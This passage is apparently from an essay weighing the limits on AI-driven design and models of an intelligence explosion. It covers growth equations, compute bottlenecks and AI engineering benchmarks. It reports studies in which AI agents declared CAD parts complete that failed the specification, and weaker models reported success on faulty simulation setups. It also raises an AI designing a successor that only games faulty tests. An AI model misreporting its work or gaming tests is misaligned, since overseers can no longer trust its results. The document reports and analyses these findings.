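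Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks this argument into a chain of premises and disputes nearly all of them. The proofs of hardness mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, while a designer needs a good answer in one particular case. Mathematicians have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, even though there are far too many possible routes to check one by one. For 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible, which is equivalent to an extra five metres or less on a ten-kilometre trip.

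Designers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot doesn't need eyesight as good as a person's if barcodes on the floor mark its location. Changing the problem depends much more on having an idea than on computing speed, so greater intelligence would help most here.

Branwen's other main reply is that small advantages add up. The chess program Komodo's 2016 rating implies that it would score about 94 percent per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. Similarly, a delivery company that cuts its costs by 1 or 2 percent has a big advantage over rivals whose profit is a few percent of revenue.

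That reply works well when one design competes against another, but less well when a design must meet a fixed physical threshold. A fusion plant that produces 99 percent of the energy it uses has no advantage over a coal plant. A near-perfect answer is also only as good as the model used to find it. Finding a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest is pointless if the distances on the map are wrong by 1 percent.

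Even so, this kind of hardness probably prevents few practical devices. More intelligence eases it by finding better shortcuts and easier versions of the problem, but can't remove it unless researchers are wrong about which problems are hard. OpenAI's reported disproof of the exponential time hypothesis suggests they were wrong in at least one respect.

### When changing one part changes the others

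A bigger battery makes an electric car heavier, so the car needs stronger brakes and suspension, which add more weight. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) presents a simple model of this problem. It treats a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. Changing one part also affects others, and d is the total number of parts involved in each change. The model picks a part at random, draws new random costs for it and the parts it affects, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

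In the simplest case, a part affects no others (d = 1), and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of all attempts make the part cheaper when it costs 0.5, but only one in ten does when it costs 0.1. Improvements therefore get rarer as the part gets cheaper, and after t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t).

It's much harder to improve several parts at once. If three linked parts cost 0.1 each, a redesign is an improvement only if their new costs, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, add up to less than 0.3. The chance of that is 0.3³/6 = 0.0045, or about one in 220. Most attempts fail because a gain in one part comes with a bigger loss in another.

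In general, after many attempts, the model gives

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part, and it equals 1 when all costs are equally likely. To halve the cost, designers must multiply the total number of attempts by 2^(γd).

| Parts affected by each change (d), with γ = 1 | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after 1,000 times as many attempts |
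|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | One thousandth |
| 3 | 8 times as many | One tenth |
| 6 | 64 times as many | About one third |

The last column matters for AI because cheap automated labour would mostly supply more attempts. A thousandfold increase in attempts greatly improves a technology whose parts are independent, but only modestly improves one where every change disturbs five other parts.

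The number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each change affects the same small number of parts. When some parts have more links than others, the parts that are hardest to improve eventually make up most of the cost. If there is only one such part, progress comes in occasional large jumps.

When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Solar panels got cheaper at roughly that rate with each doubling of installed capacity, and McNerney and colleagues note that the figure is common in studies of other products. But the match only weakly supports the model, because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately, and a suitable γ could make the model fit almost any rate.

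Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested whether technologies whose parts interact more improve more slowly. They compared 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. To estimate interaction, they took the 100 most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words that tend to appear when one part causes trouble for another, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". The words were most common in aircraft patents and least common in CT scanner patents. Technologies with fewer of the words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count.

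That correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in the rates, which is a lot for such a crude measure. But patent writers also use words like "disadvantage" to make older inventions look bad, so the count may partly reflect each field's writing habits.

Physics determines some of the links between parts. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chip designers can electrically isolate one component from the next because a chip needs very little power to process information. A high-power machine works efficiently only if its parts are matched to each other, and its side effects, such as heat and vibration, can be about as powerful as its useful output. Designers who need to save weight also make one part do several jobs. A very intelligent designer of jet engines could find a better arrangement of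 parts, but heat would still spread beyond the combustor.

The model also assumes that designers try things at random, and McNerney and colleagues say an intelligent designer should do better. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, tested how much better by redesigning a magnesium stent, a tiny mesh tube that holds an artery open. A balloon expands the stent inside the artery, which strains the metal at the bends of its zigzag struts. The goal was to reduce this strain with a design that was no narrower, used no more metal and shortened no more as it expanded.

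About 1,650 numbers described the stent's shape, and the researchers allowed 15 simulations of around two hours each. Many conventional optimisers would have needed more than 1,650 simulations just to try changing each number once. GPT-6 Astra read the detailed results, wrote its own code to analyse them, and proposed up to three new designs at a time. It reduced the strain measure by 32 percent, and the model use cost $19. Tosca, a program engineers already use to refine shapes, started from the same design with the same budget and reduced the measure by about 10 percent before it stopped improving.

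To check whether the model was learning from the simulations, Starostina and colleagues secretly swapped the strain figures between bends. The model then predicted the highest strain in the wrong places and no longer aimed its changes at the bends under the most strain. So its success didn't come only from prior knowledge of stents.

The AI's advantage was smaller on an easier problem, a single bend described by four numbers, where a good conventional optimiser was competitive. Tosca also did well at refining a stent that the AI had already redesigned. The evidence comes from one part and one main run, so it doesn't show how often the method works. But it suggests that intelligence can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed for a design with many linked features, which extra labour alone would not do.

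### Waiting for results

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence can't replace experiments. The title is his name for the belief that a smart enough mind could solve problems just by thinking about them. He argues that an AI that had read every paper on ageing still wouldn't know how cells age, because nobody has collected enough of the right data. Collecting it takes time, since cells work at the same speed however intelligent the scientist studying them is. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly does expect AI to speed up science, but not to deliver a cure for ageing within days of AI arriving.

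Kelly may underestimate how much is left to find in old data. The scenario he criticises has an AI solve protein folding in a few hours. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of many proteins by computation, where laboratories once took months or years to determine each one. But it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so Kelly could say that the experiments came first.

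One of Kelly's readers replied that scientists increasingly experiment on detailed computer models of the world, so that "the experimentation on the model IS the thinking". Kelly's essay already contains part of an answer, which is that somebody has to check the model against the real process, and that check takes as long as the process does.

The stent shows how much the choice of model can matter. The AI's simulations covered only the stent's expansion, and in that simulation an earlier AI design had 25 percent less strain than the original. The researchers then checked this design in a more complete simulation, which included squeezing the stent onto its balloon before expansion and took 17 to 39 hours per run. There the design had only 14 percent less strain. Neither simulation covers what happens in an artery over the following months, which only a trial in a living body can show.

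Even where real tests are unavoidable, designers can run more of them at once or choose them better. Suppose an engineer wants the thinnest of 1,024 possible beams that will hold a load, and knows that the thickest one will. Testing them in order could take about a thousand tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, but the engineer needs each result before choosing the next test. With 31 tests at a time, the first round narrows the range to 32 beams and the second identifies the thinnest one that holds. With 1,023 beams and enough equipment, the engineer could finish in a single round.

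So intelligence can cut the number of tests, and money can cut the number of rounds, but the engineer still needs at least one round. If each beam has to carry the load for ten years, that round takes ten years. The engineer can't test 120 beams for a month each and add up the months, because none of them would reach the age at which rust or fatigue sets in. Engineers do speed up ageing with heat or heavier loads, but they also need experiments to establish that the material fails in the same way under those conditions.

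Designers could also skip some tests if AI could predict the results. Yong and Camburn (2026) studied this in *Predictive Prototyping*. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sketches and descriptions of 12 devices that people had already built, including a thumb-powered torch, a ventilator and an electric go-kart, and asked it to predict each prototype's cost and performance. In one version of the experiment, the model could also search a database of more than 20,000 projects from Instructables, a website where hobbyists explain how they built things. Thirty designers and engineers made the same predictions.

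| Typical error | One expert | Group of 30 experts | Model with database, asked once | Model with database, asked 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 194% | 85% | 20% | 12% |
| Performance | 385% | 211% | 33% | 22% |

Part of the model's very large lead may come from the setup. Some experts mistook a model rocket for a space rocket and greatly overestimated its cost and thrust. Several designs also came from online repositories, so the model may have found or remembered some of the answers. Without the database, its errors on a single try were 58 percent for cost and 109 percent for performance.

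The experts did better than the model at predicting which problems users would run into. Their answers scored 81 for similarity to the problems the original builders had reported, and the model's scored 72, though the scores came from software that compared individual words.

Yong and Camburn also built one of the model's suggestions, a hairdryer nozzle with thin internal fins. The model predicted 10 to 15 percent more airflow and 6 to 12 percent less noise. On the test bench, average airflow rose by 10 percent and noise fell by 3 percent. A nozzle from a conventional design program was quieter but had less airflow than the original. If predictions like these hold up, a team could build one prototype instead of three. The predictions work best for ordinary devices, though, because hobbyists have published the results of thousands of similar ones. Yong and Camburn point out that there is much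 less public data on satellites or rocket thrusters, where prototypes cost far more and skipping one would be most valuable.

Intelligence therefore eases the limit Kelly describes by making better use of old data and needing fewer new tests, but it doesn't shorten slow processes. How much this matters varies a lot between technologies. An engineer can test a computer program in seconds, while a drug meant to prevent dementia may need years of trials.

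### Know-how and responsibility

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, disputes Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. In his 2026 Arab News column *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, he compares invention to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Similarly, a drug discovered by AI doesn't help patients until somebody runs the trials, obtains approval and sets up a factory.

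If a drug takes two years to design and eight more to reach patients, an AI that designs it instantly saves only two of those ten years. If the AI also halves the time the later steps take, it saves six. This arithmetic is a good argument against expecting instant results from automated design, but it doesn't show that the later steps will stay slow.

Frey thinks some limits on practical design will remain because they depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. When Henry Ford began mass-producing the Model T, delegations came from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union to see his factories. Drawings of the car weren't enough, because the visitors needed to learn the order of the work, the tools, and how workers solved small problems every day.

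But those delegations went home and their countries built car factories too, so people could acquire the knowledge by watching and practising. An AI that controlled factory machines could presumably learn in a similar way. It would then have an advantage over any foreman, because its owner could copy what it had learned to every other factory overnight.

Frey expects a reply like this, and answers that workers may not want to let cameras and microphones record what they know, and that European privacy law would be an obstacle. These obstacles are real, but they vary by country and don't apply to what a company learns from running its own robots. If he is right about the factories, the limit is access to the shop floor, which intelligence alone doesn't provide.

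He also argues that an AI would have to outperform people who are using AI, not just people on their own. His evidence comes from Go, where researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. Branwen draws nearly the opposite lesson from Go, writing that by 2018 a person working with a program added nothing to its play. Both can be right, because finding a program's weak spot as its opponent is different from improving its moves as its partner. Engineering may be closer to Frey's case, since engineers also have to deal with unusual conditions, such as a cold morning at the launch pad. But if the weaknesses of AI systems are known and rare, people might need only to check for them, which is a much smaller job than designing.

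Frey's last condition is that machines would have to take over responsibility along with thinking. He says little about how this limits invention, but in aviation and medicine, for example, somebody has to decide that a product is safe enough and answer for it if people die. A more intelligent designer can give regulators better evidence sooner. But how much evidence is enough depends on how much risk people choose to accept, so more intelligence doesn't change this limit. A government could speed up approval by changing the rules, without any AI.

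### Tests of whole engineering jobs

Engineers rarely get a problem as well prepared as the stent. They have to choose the software, build the model, set up the simulation and notice when something has gone wrong. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,301 tasks that involve this kind of work in 26 professional programs, such as modelling a part, laying out a circuit board or preparing instructions for a machine tool. A program then opens the finished files and checks whether they meet the requirements.

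Seven models attempted 306 of the tasks. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-6 Astra. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100. Some tasks required carrying a design through several programs, and only 3.6 percent of all attempts at those succeeded.

A model can score low on long tasks even if it gets most steps right. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of getting 20 steps right in a row. The scores also partly measure how well a model operates software. Every model did worse on the same kind of engineering when it had to use a mouse and keyboard than when it could type commands. Better tools for AI systems could therefore raise the scores a good deal even if the models got no better at design.

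More worryingly, many of the failed attempts ended with the AI announcing that it had finished. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) studies this problem in computer-aided design (CAD), with 13 tasks and 122 checks on the finished parts. Its main set of runs included 31 "silent failures", in which the AI declared a part complete that didn't meet the specification. If an engineer has to recheck every dimension, the AI saves much less time than its speed suggests.

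A part can also have the right dimensions and still not work. *CADEngBench* (2026) puts each design through progressively harder checks, from whether the file opens to whether the part behaves correctly when somebody changes a dimension or simulates a load on it. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tests 46 kinds of mechanism, each of which has to perform its whole job in a physics simulation. Models succeeded more often there when they could run organised tests and got a diagnosis of what had failed. So part of their weakness is a lack of checking, which developers can address.

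All this makes the stent result look less surprising. People had chosen the goal, written the simulation and defined the 1,650 numbers, and a program checked that every proposed shape was buildable. Starostina and colleagues kept a person in charge of setting up the simulation because weaker models accepted faulty setups and reported success. Current models can be very good at the design step but unreliable at the work around it.

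The AI-designed hardware that has got furthest towards practical use is mostly small parts with precise requirements, such as NASA's antenna, Princeton's radio chips and the AlphaEvolve circuit that Google reports using. The antenna has flown in space, which is a better test than any benchmark. In each case, an organisation knew how to manufacture the part and had a place for it in a larger machine. These examples don't show that AI can take a whole new product from an idea to regular use.

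### From written code to used software

Software should be the easiest technology for AI to deliver, since it needs no factory and costs almost nothing to copy. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

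| Stage of the work | Output with autocomplete alone (1 = no AI) | Output with autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent with all the tools, while releases rose by only 30 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the release figure excludes agents that work alone. These agents can't publish releases themselves, and the researchers had no good way to measure their contribution to one. Excluding these agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, so most of the gap remains.

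Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with the same weak-link idea as Frey. Each stage combines the work from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and testing, and neither is a good substitute for the other. A standard formula for this, with the values they estimated from autocomplete, is

y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the factor by which work arriving from the previous stage increases, and y is the factor by which the next stage's output increases if human effort there stays the same. With 3.3 times as many lines of code, the formula gives about 1.55 times as many changed files, close to the 1.5 the researchers measured. Even with an unlimited supply of code, y would be only about 1.59, an increase of less than 60 percent in the next stage's output.

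Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of changed files by 187 percent, much more than the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, probably because they also do some of the work at later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages as the tools improve, and that the gap between coding and releases may narrow.

Developers who adopt a new tool may be about to start a busy period anyway, which would make any tool appear to increase their activity. The researchers checked this with two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on activity, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised it by about 23 percent. Agents that work alongside a developer raised it by 109 percent, so timing explains at most a small part of the increase.

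A count of releases is still a rough measure of useful output. If AI helps a team put twice as many improvements into each version, the number of releases doesn't change. The study also misses most software that companies write for their own use. To see whether people were using new software more, the researchers looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

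## The argument from better design to an intelligence explosion

AI systems are software, so the gap between writing code and releasing a product matters for them too. If automated labour multiplied the code written inside an AI company by ten but its models improved only 30 percent faster, progress would speed up slightly and then hold at that rate. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to help produce the next one, and the improvements to keep coming faster.

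### The premises

Written out, Good's argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do both the inventive and the routine work of designing AI.
2. Better AI systems do this work better.
3. Further improvements don't get harder to find so quickly that they cancel out the extra research.
4. Nothing else that AI research needs runs short.

All four have to stay true while AI improves a great deal, and the limits on practical design threaten each of them.

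AI systems have been good at design steps that people prepared for them, as with the stent, but unreliable at doing the preparation themselves. If people still have to choose the research problems and catch the faulty experiments, the number of people who can do this limits AI research, no matter how many AI researchers a company runs.

Whether a better AI is better at designing AI depends partly on how its designs are evaluated. A lab can measure exactly how much computing a training method saves, but it can measure a new model's intelligence only indirectly, through tests. If the tests are faulty, an AI that designs its successor to do well on them may produce one that is better only at the tests.

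Improvements also get harder to find when the parts of a design affect each other. In McNerney and colleagues' model, with γ = 1, doubling the total number of attempts at most doubles a design's efficiency. If AI design worked like this, extra researchers would never improve designs enough to keep progress accelerating. But the model's designers try changes at random, and the stent example suggests that an intelligent designer can do much better.

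Finally, AI research needs experiments, which take chips and time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the result.

### Yudkowsky and Chollet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made his most careful case for an intelligence explosion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treats self-improvement as an investment and asks whether a mind that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough extra intelligence to make the next improvement. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one other to split on average, and grows if it causes slightly more than one.

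Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are high comes from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans can do vastly more. Evolution also didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence were much harder than the last, getting to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer. He adds that people have made technology advance faster and faster with brains that hardly changed, whereas an AI doing the research could also improve its own intelligence.

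This is decent evidence that intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve below the human level, but it is little evidence of what happens above that level. People also owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to knowledge they pass on. That point is central to *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google.

Chollet argued that a mind works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, so intelligence can't be increased by changing the brain alone. A child who grows up without other people, for example, never develops normal human abilities. In his view, most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions rather than in people's heads. No single person has designed a mind smarter than their own, and he argued that if anything does, it will be a whole civilisation. Civilisation already improves itself,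 since science produces better tools for science, but Chollet thinks scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially.

Yudkowsky replied soon afterwards that human brains work much better than other primates' brains in a wide range of settings, including some that evolution never prepared them for, such as the Moon. So one mind can be far better than another generally. That October he had also drawn attention to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go from the rules alone, using no human games and none of the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many centuries. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

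Yudkowsky has a better argument than Chollet about whether the idea of general intelligence makes sense. His Go example is weaker, because most of the world doesn't have fixed rules like Go's. Chollet's point about single brains is weaker now than when he made it, because an AI company can run many copies of an AI that share their work, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. Such a group is closer to a small civilisation than to one brain.

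His point about linear progress is harder to dismiss. But AI systems that do research might be able to double their own numbers by making a discovery, which human scientists have never been able to do. Whether that would be enough to offset diminishing returns depends on how large each effect is.

### A model of the loop

Most attempts to answer it start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of ideas in a whole economy. Applied to AI, and in suitable units, it is

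growth rate of S = R^λ / S^β

Here S is software efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the computing power, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate of S. A lower value means researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once S has quadrupled.

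While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more of them. If AI does all the research, doubling S lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate then becomes S^(λ−β), which rises with S if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this through the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

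Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. Each time S doubles, the extra researchers double the growth rate, while the greater difficulty divides it by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Growth is therefore 1.41 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the following ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point S in the model is infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, so something the model leaves out has to limit growth before then.

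Now suppose that the researchers need chips for their experiments and the number of chips is fixed. Extra researchers then help less, so λ might fall to 0.4. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, while the greater difficulty still divides it by 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.07 times as long as the last. Efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly, so there is no explosion.

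### Estimates of the returns to research

In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and results by earlier estimates of how much less computing each generation of methods needed. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields start well below 1.

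The best-known recent case for taking an explosion seriously, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), relies on these figures. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote it with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model writes about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI researchers as good as the best people would cost no more to run than today's models.

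They then average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r of about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The same equation predicts infinitely fast progress about two months later, so the model is already close to breaking down when it predicts the tenfold speedup.

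The value of λ is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is still about right even if λ and β are not. But r determines only whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. If r stays the same and λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

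Counting papers also measures effort poorly. Language models use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves out the work behind it. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated effort from the growth in OpenAI's staff and computing power since 2022. The growth rates they give imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out what OpenAI learns from everyone else, and Ho and Whitfill suspect that such omissions make r look too low.

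Other errors could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew quickly during the years the estimates cover, and that some software improvements pay off only at large scale, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also count a smarter researcher as some number of ordinary ones, although a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to do what one brilliant one can.

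Some forecasters are much more confident than these numbers justify. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An r between 0.4 and 3.2 can't support that date on its own.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

All these estimates of r leave out the supply of chips after automation. During a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips stayed almost constant. If research needs both, the shortage of chips would matter more and more.

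Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction by dividing r by three. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the input to AI research and labour for one third, so in a standard economic formula, adding labour alone has only a third of the effect of adding both. The correction puts all their estimates of r below 1. In the table, ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, and the last column is calculated from the model.

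| Assumptions | r | Each doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5, first doubling 12 months | 2 | 0.71 times as long | 40 months |
| The same, but fixed computing power cuts λ to 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 times as long | 14 years |
| Chan and colleagues' averages, first doubling 4.5 months | 1.4 | 0.76 times as long | 18 months |
| The same averages, with λ divided by three | 0.46 | 1.46 times as long | 35 years |

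The assumption about chips makes the difference between a year and a half and a working lifetime. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test it by looking at how four AI companies responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when computing power got much cheaper and wages rose. For each 1 percent fall in the price of computing relative to wages, the companies increased their computing power per employee by about 2.6 percent. A figure above 1 suggests that computing power and employees can replace each other fairly easily, in which case a vast supply of AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

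But the experiments also got larger. A result from a tiny model may not hold for a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's biggest training runs. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the figure dropped from 2.6 to −0.1. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

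Neither result is solid. The study has only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. It also assumes, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Whitfill and Wu admit that this assumption could badly distort the result for large experiments, because it implies that the companies could always run the same number of them.

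Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, discusses a case between easy replacement and none at all in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He uses the same kind of formula as Demirer and colleagues' account of coding and releases, but makes each input depend less on the other. With the value he considers for this dependence, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by no more than about 30 times. At that limit, a month of research would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

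Supporters of the explosion reply that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing power. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get faster as AI improves. This reply works if researchers keep running experiments of the same quality, but not if they use the savings to train more capable models on all the chips they have, because an experiment at that scale then needs as many chips as before. Getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments would help. If a company learned to trust experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many.

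Ho and Whitfill want to test this directly by randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and seeing how much they discover. Chan and colleagues want governments to make AI companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because outsiders can't estimate r well without those figures.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

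Thorstad thinks that supporters of an intelligence explosion need much stronger evidence than this, because they claim that growth will stay extremely fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, not just that AI will improve quickly for a while. Many things grow explosively only for a time. World population did for much of the twentieth century before its growth slowed, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026.

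Thorstad is especially critical of arguments from single cases. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a small increase in intelligence can lead to a large increase in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it shows only that Turing was good at designing, since many equally intelligent people of his time couldn't have done the same.

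Thorstad's general reason to expect a slowdown is that research resembles fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. In computer chips, each unit of research effort brought only an eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that this pattern comes from the problems themselves, so assigning them to machines won't get rid of it.

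The growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, though, through β, and the chip example favours the case for an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Sustaining this took an 18-fold rise in research effort, which is only a little over four doublings, so r in the model was about 5. If each improvement in chips had brought a proportional increase in the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the falling returns. The figure is too high for labour alone because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the effort in that study included spending on equipment. Still, ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out an explosion.

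Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting.

Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, so the chess results can't show on their own that returns to computing power are poor. This undercuts Thorstad's argument but doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because it doesn't settle which scale measures how good an AI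 is at research.

His remaining objection, about bottlenecks, holds up best. If nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Ord observes that a constant tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of AI progress each year, with many of the same dangers. But it would not be an explosion in Good's sense, and any further gain would have to come from speeding up the remaining tenth.

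### Software, chips and factories

How quickly AI could improve itself also depends on what it is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the Forethought researchers Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes between software, chip technology and chip production. Ord's work helps to show why the distinction matters. He defines generation time as the time between one improvement and the next one that builds on it, and proves that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. If generation time has a minimum, growth may still be extremely fast.

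In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, efficiency has doubled four times after about 31 months, and the next doubling should take three months. Suppose training a new model takes at least three months and each new model is twice as efficient as the last. Efficiency then doubles every three months. At 41 months, when efficiency would have become infinite without the limit on training time, it is about 170 times its starting level.

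Software has the shortest generation times. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the program that surrounds a model and tells it when to search or run code. Ord expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly unless the model itself improves, which takes months of training. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model can improve this way.

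A better chip design has to be manufactured before it is useful. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers whose speed doubled each time chips did. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one, then half a year, and the whole infinite series would fit within four years. But faster researchers would shorten only the design work. Manufacturing and construction would still take years, and Ord estimates that the cycle takes decades for a completely new way of printing circuits to replace today's extreme ultraviolet light. Chips are also closer to physical limits than software is, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

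Building more factories and power plants is slower still, because it means mining materials, making machines and waiting for concrete to set. But it depends much less on new ideas. A second chip factory can be a copy of the first, so progress doesn't have to stop when good ideas get scarce. If AI-controlled robots could do the work, including building more robots, growth would depend on how quickly the whole system could copy itself. Damon Binder's estimate of solar capacity doubling in weeks assumed labour of this kind.

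The software and hardware loops can also help each other. A shortage of chips might stop a software explosion, and making more chips would ease that shortage, though it would take years. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others suggesting that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks stay hard to automate.

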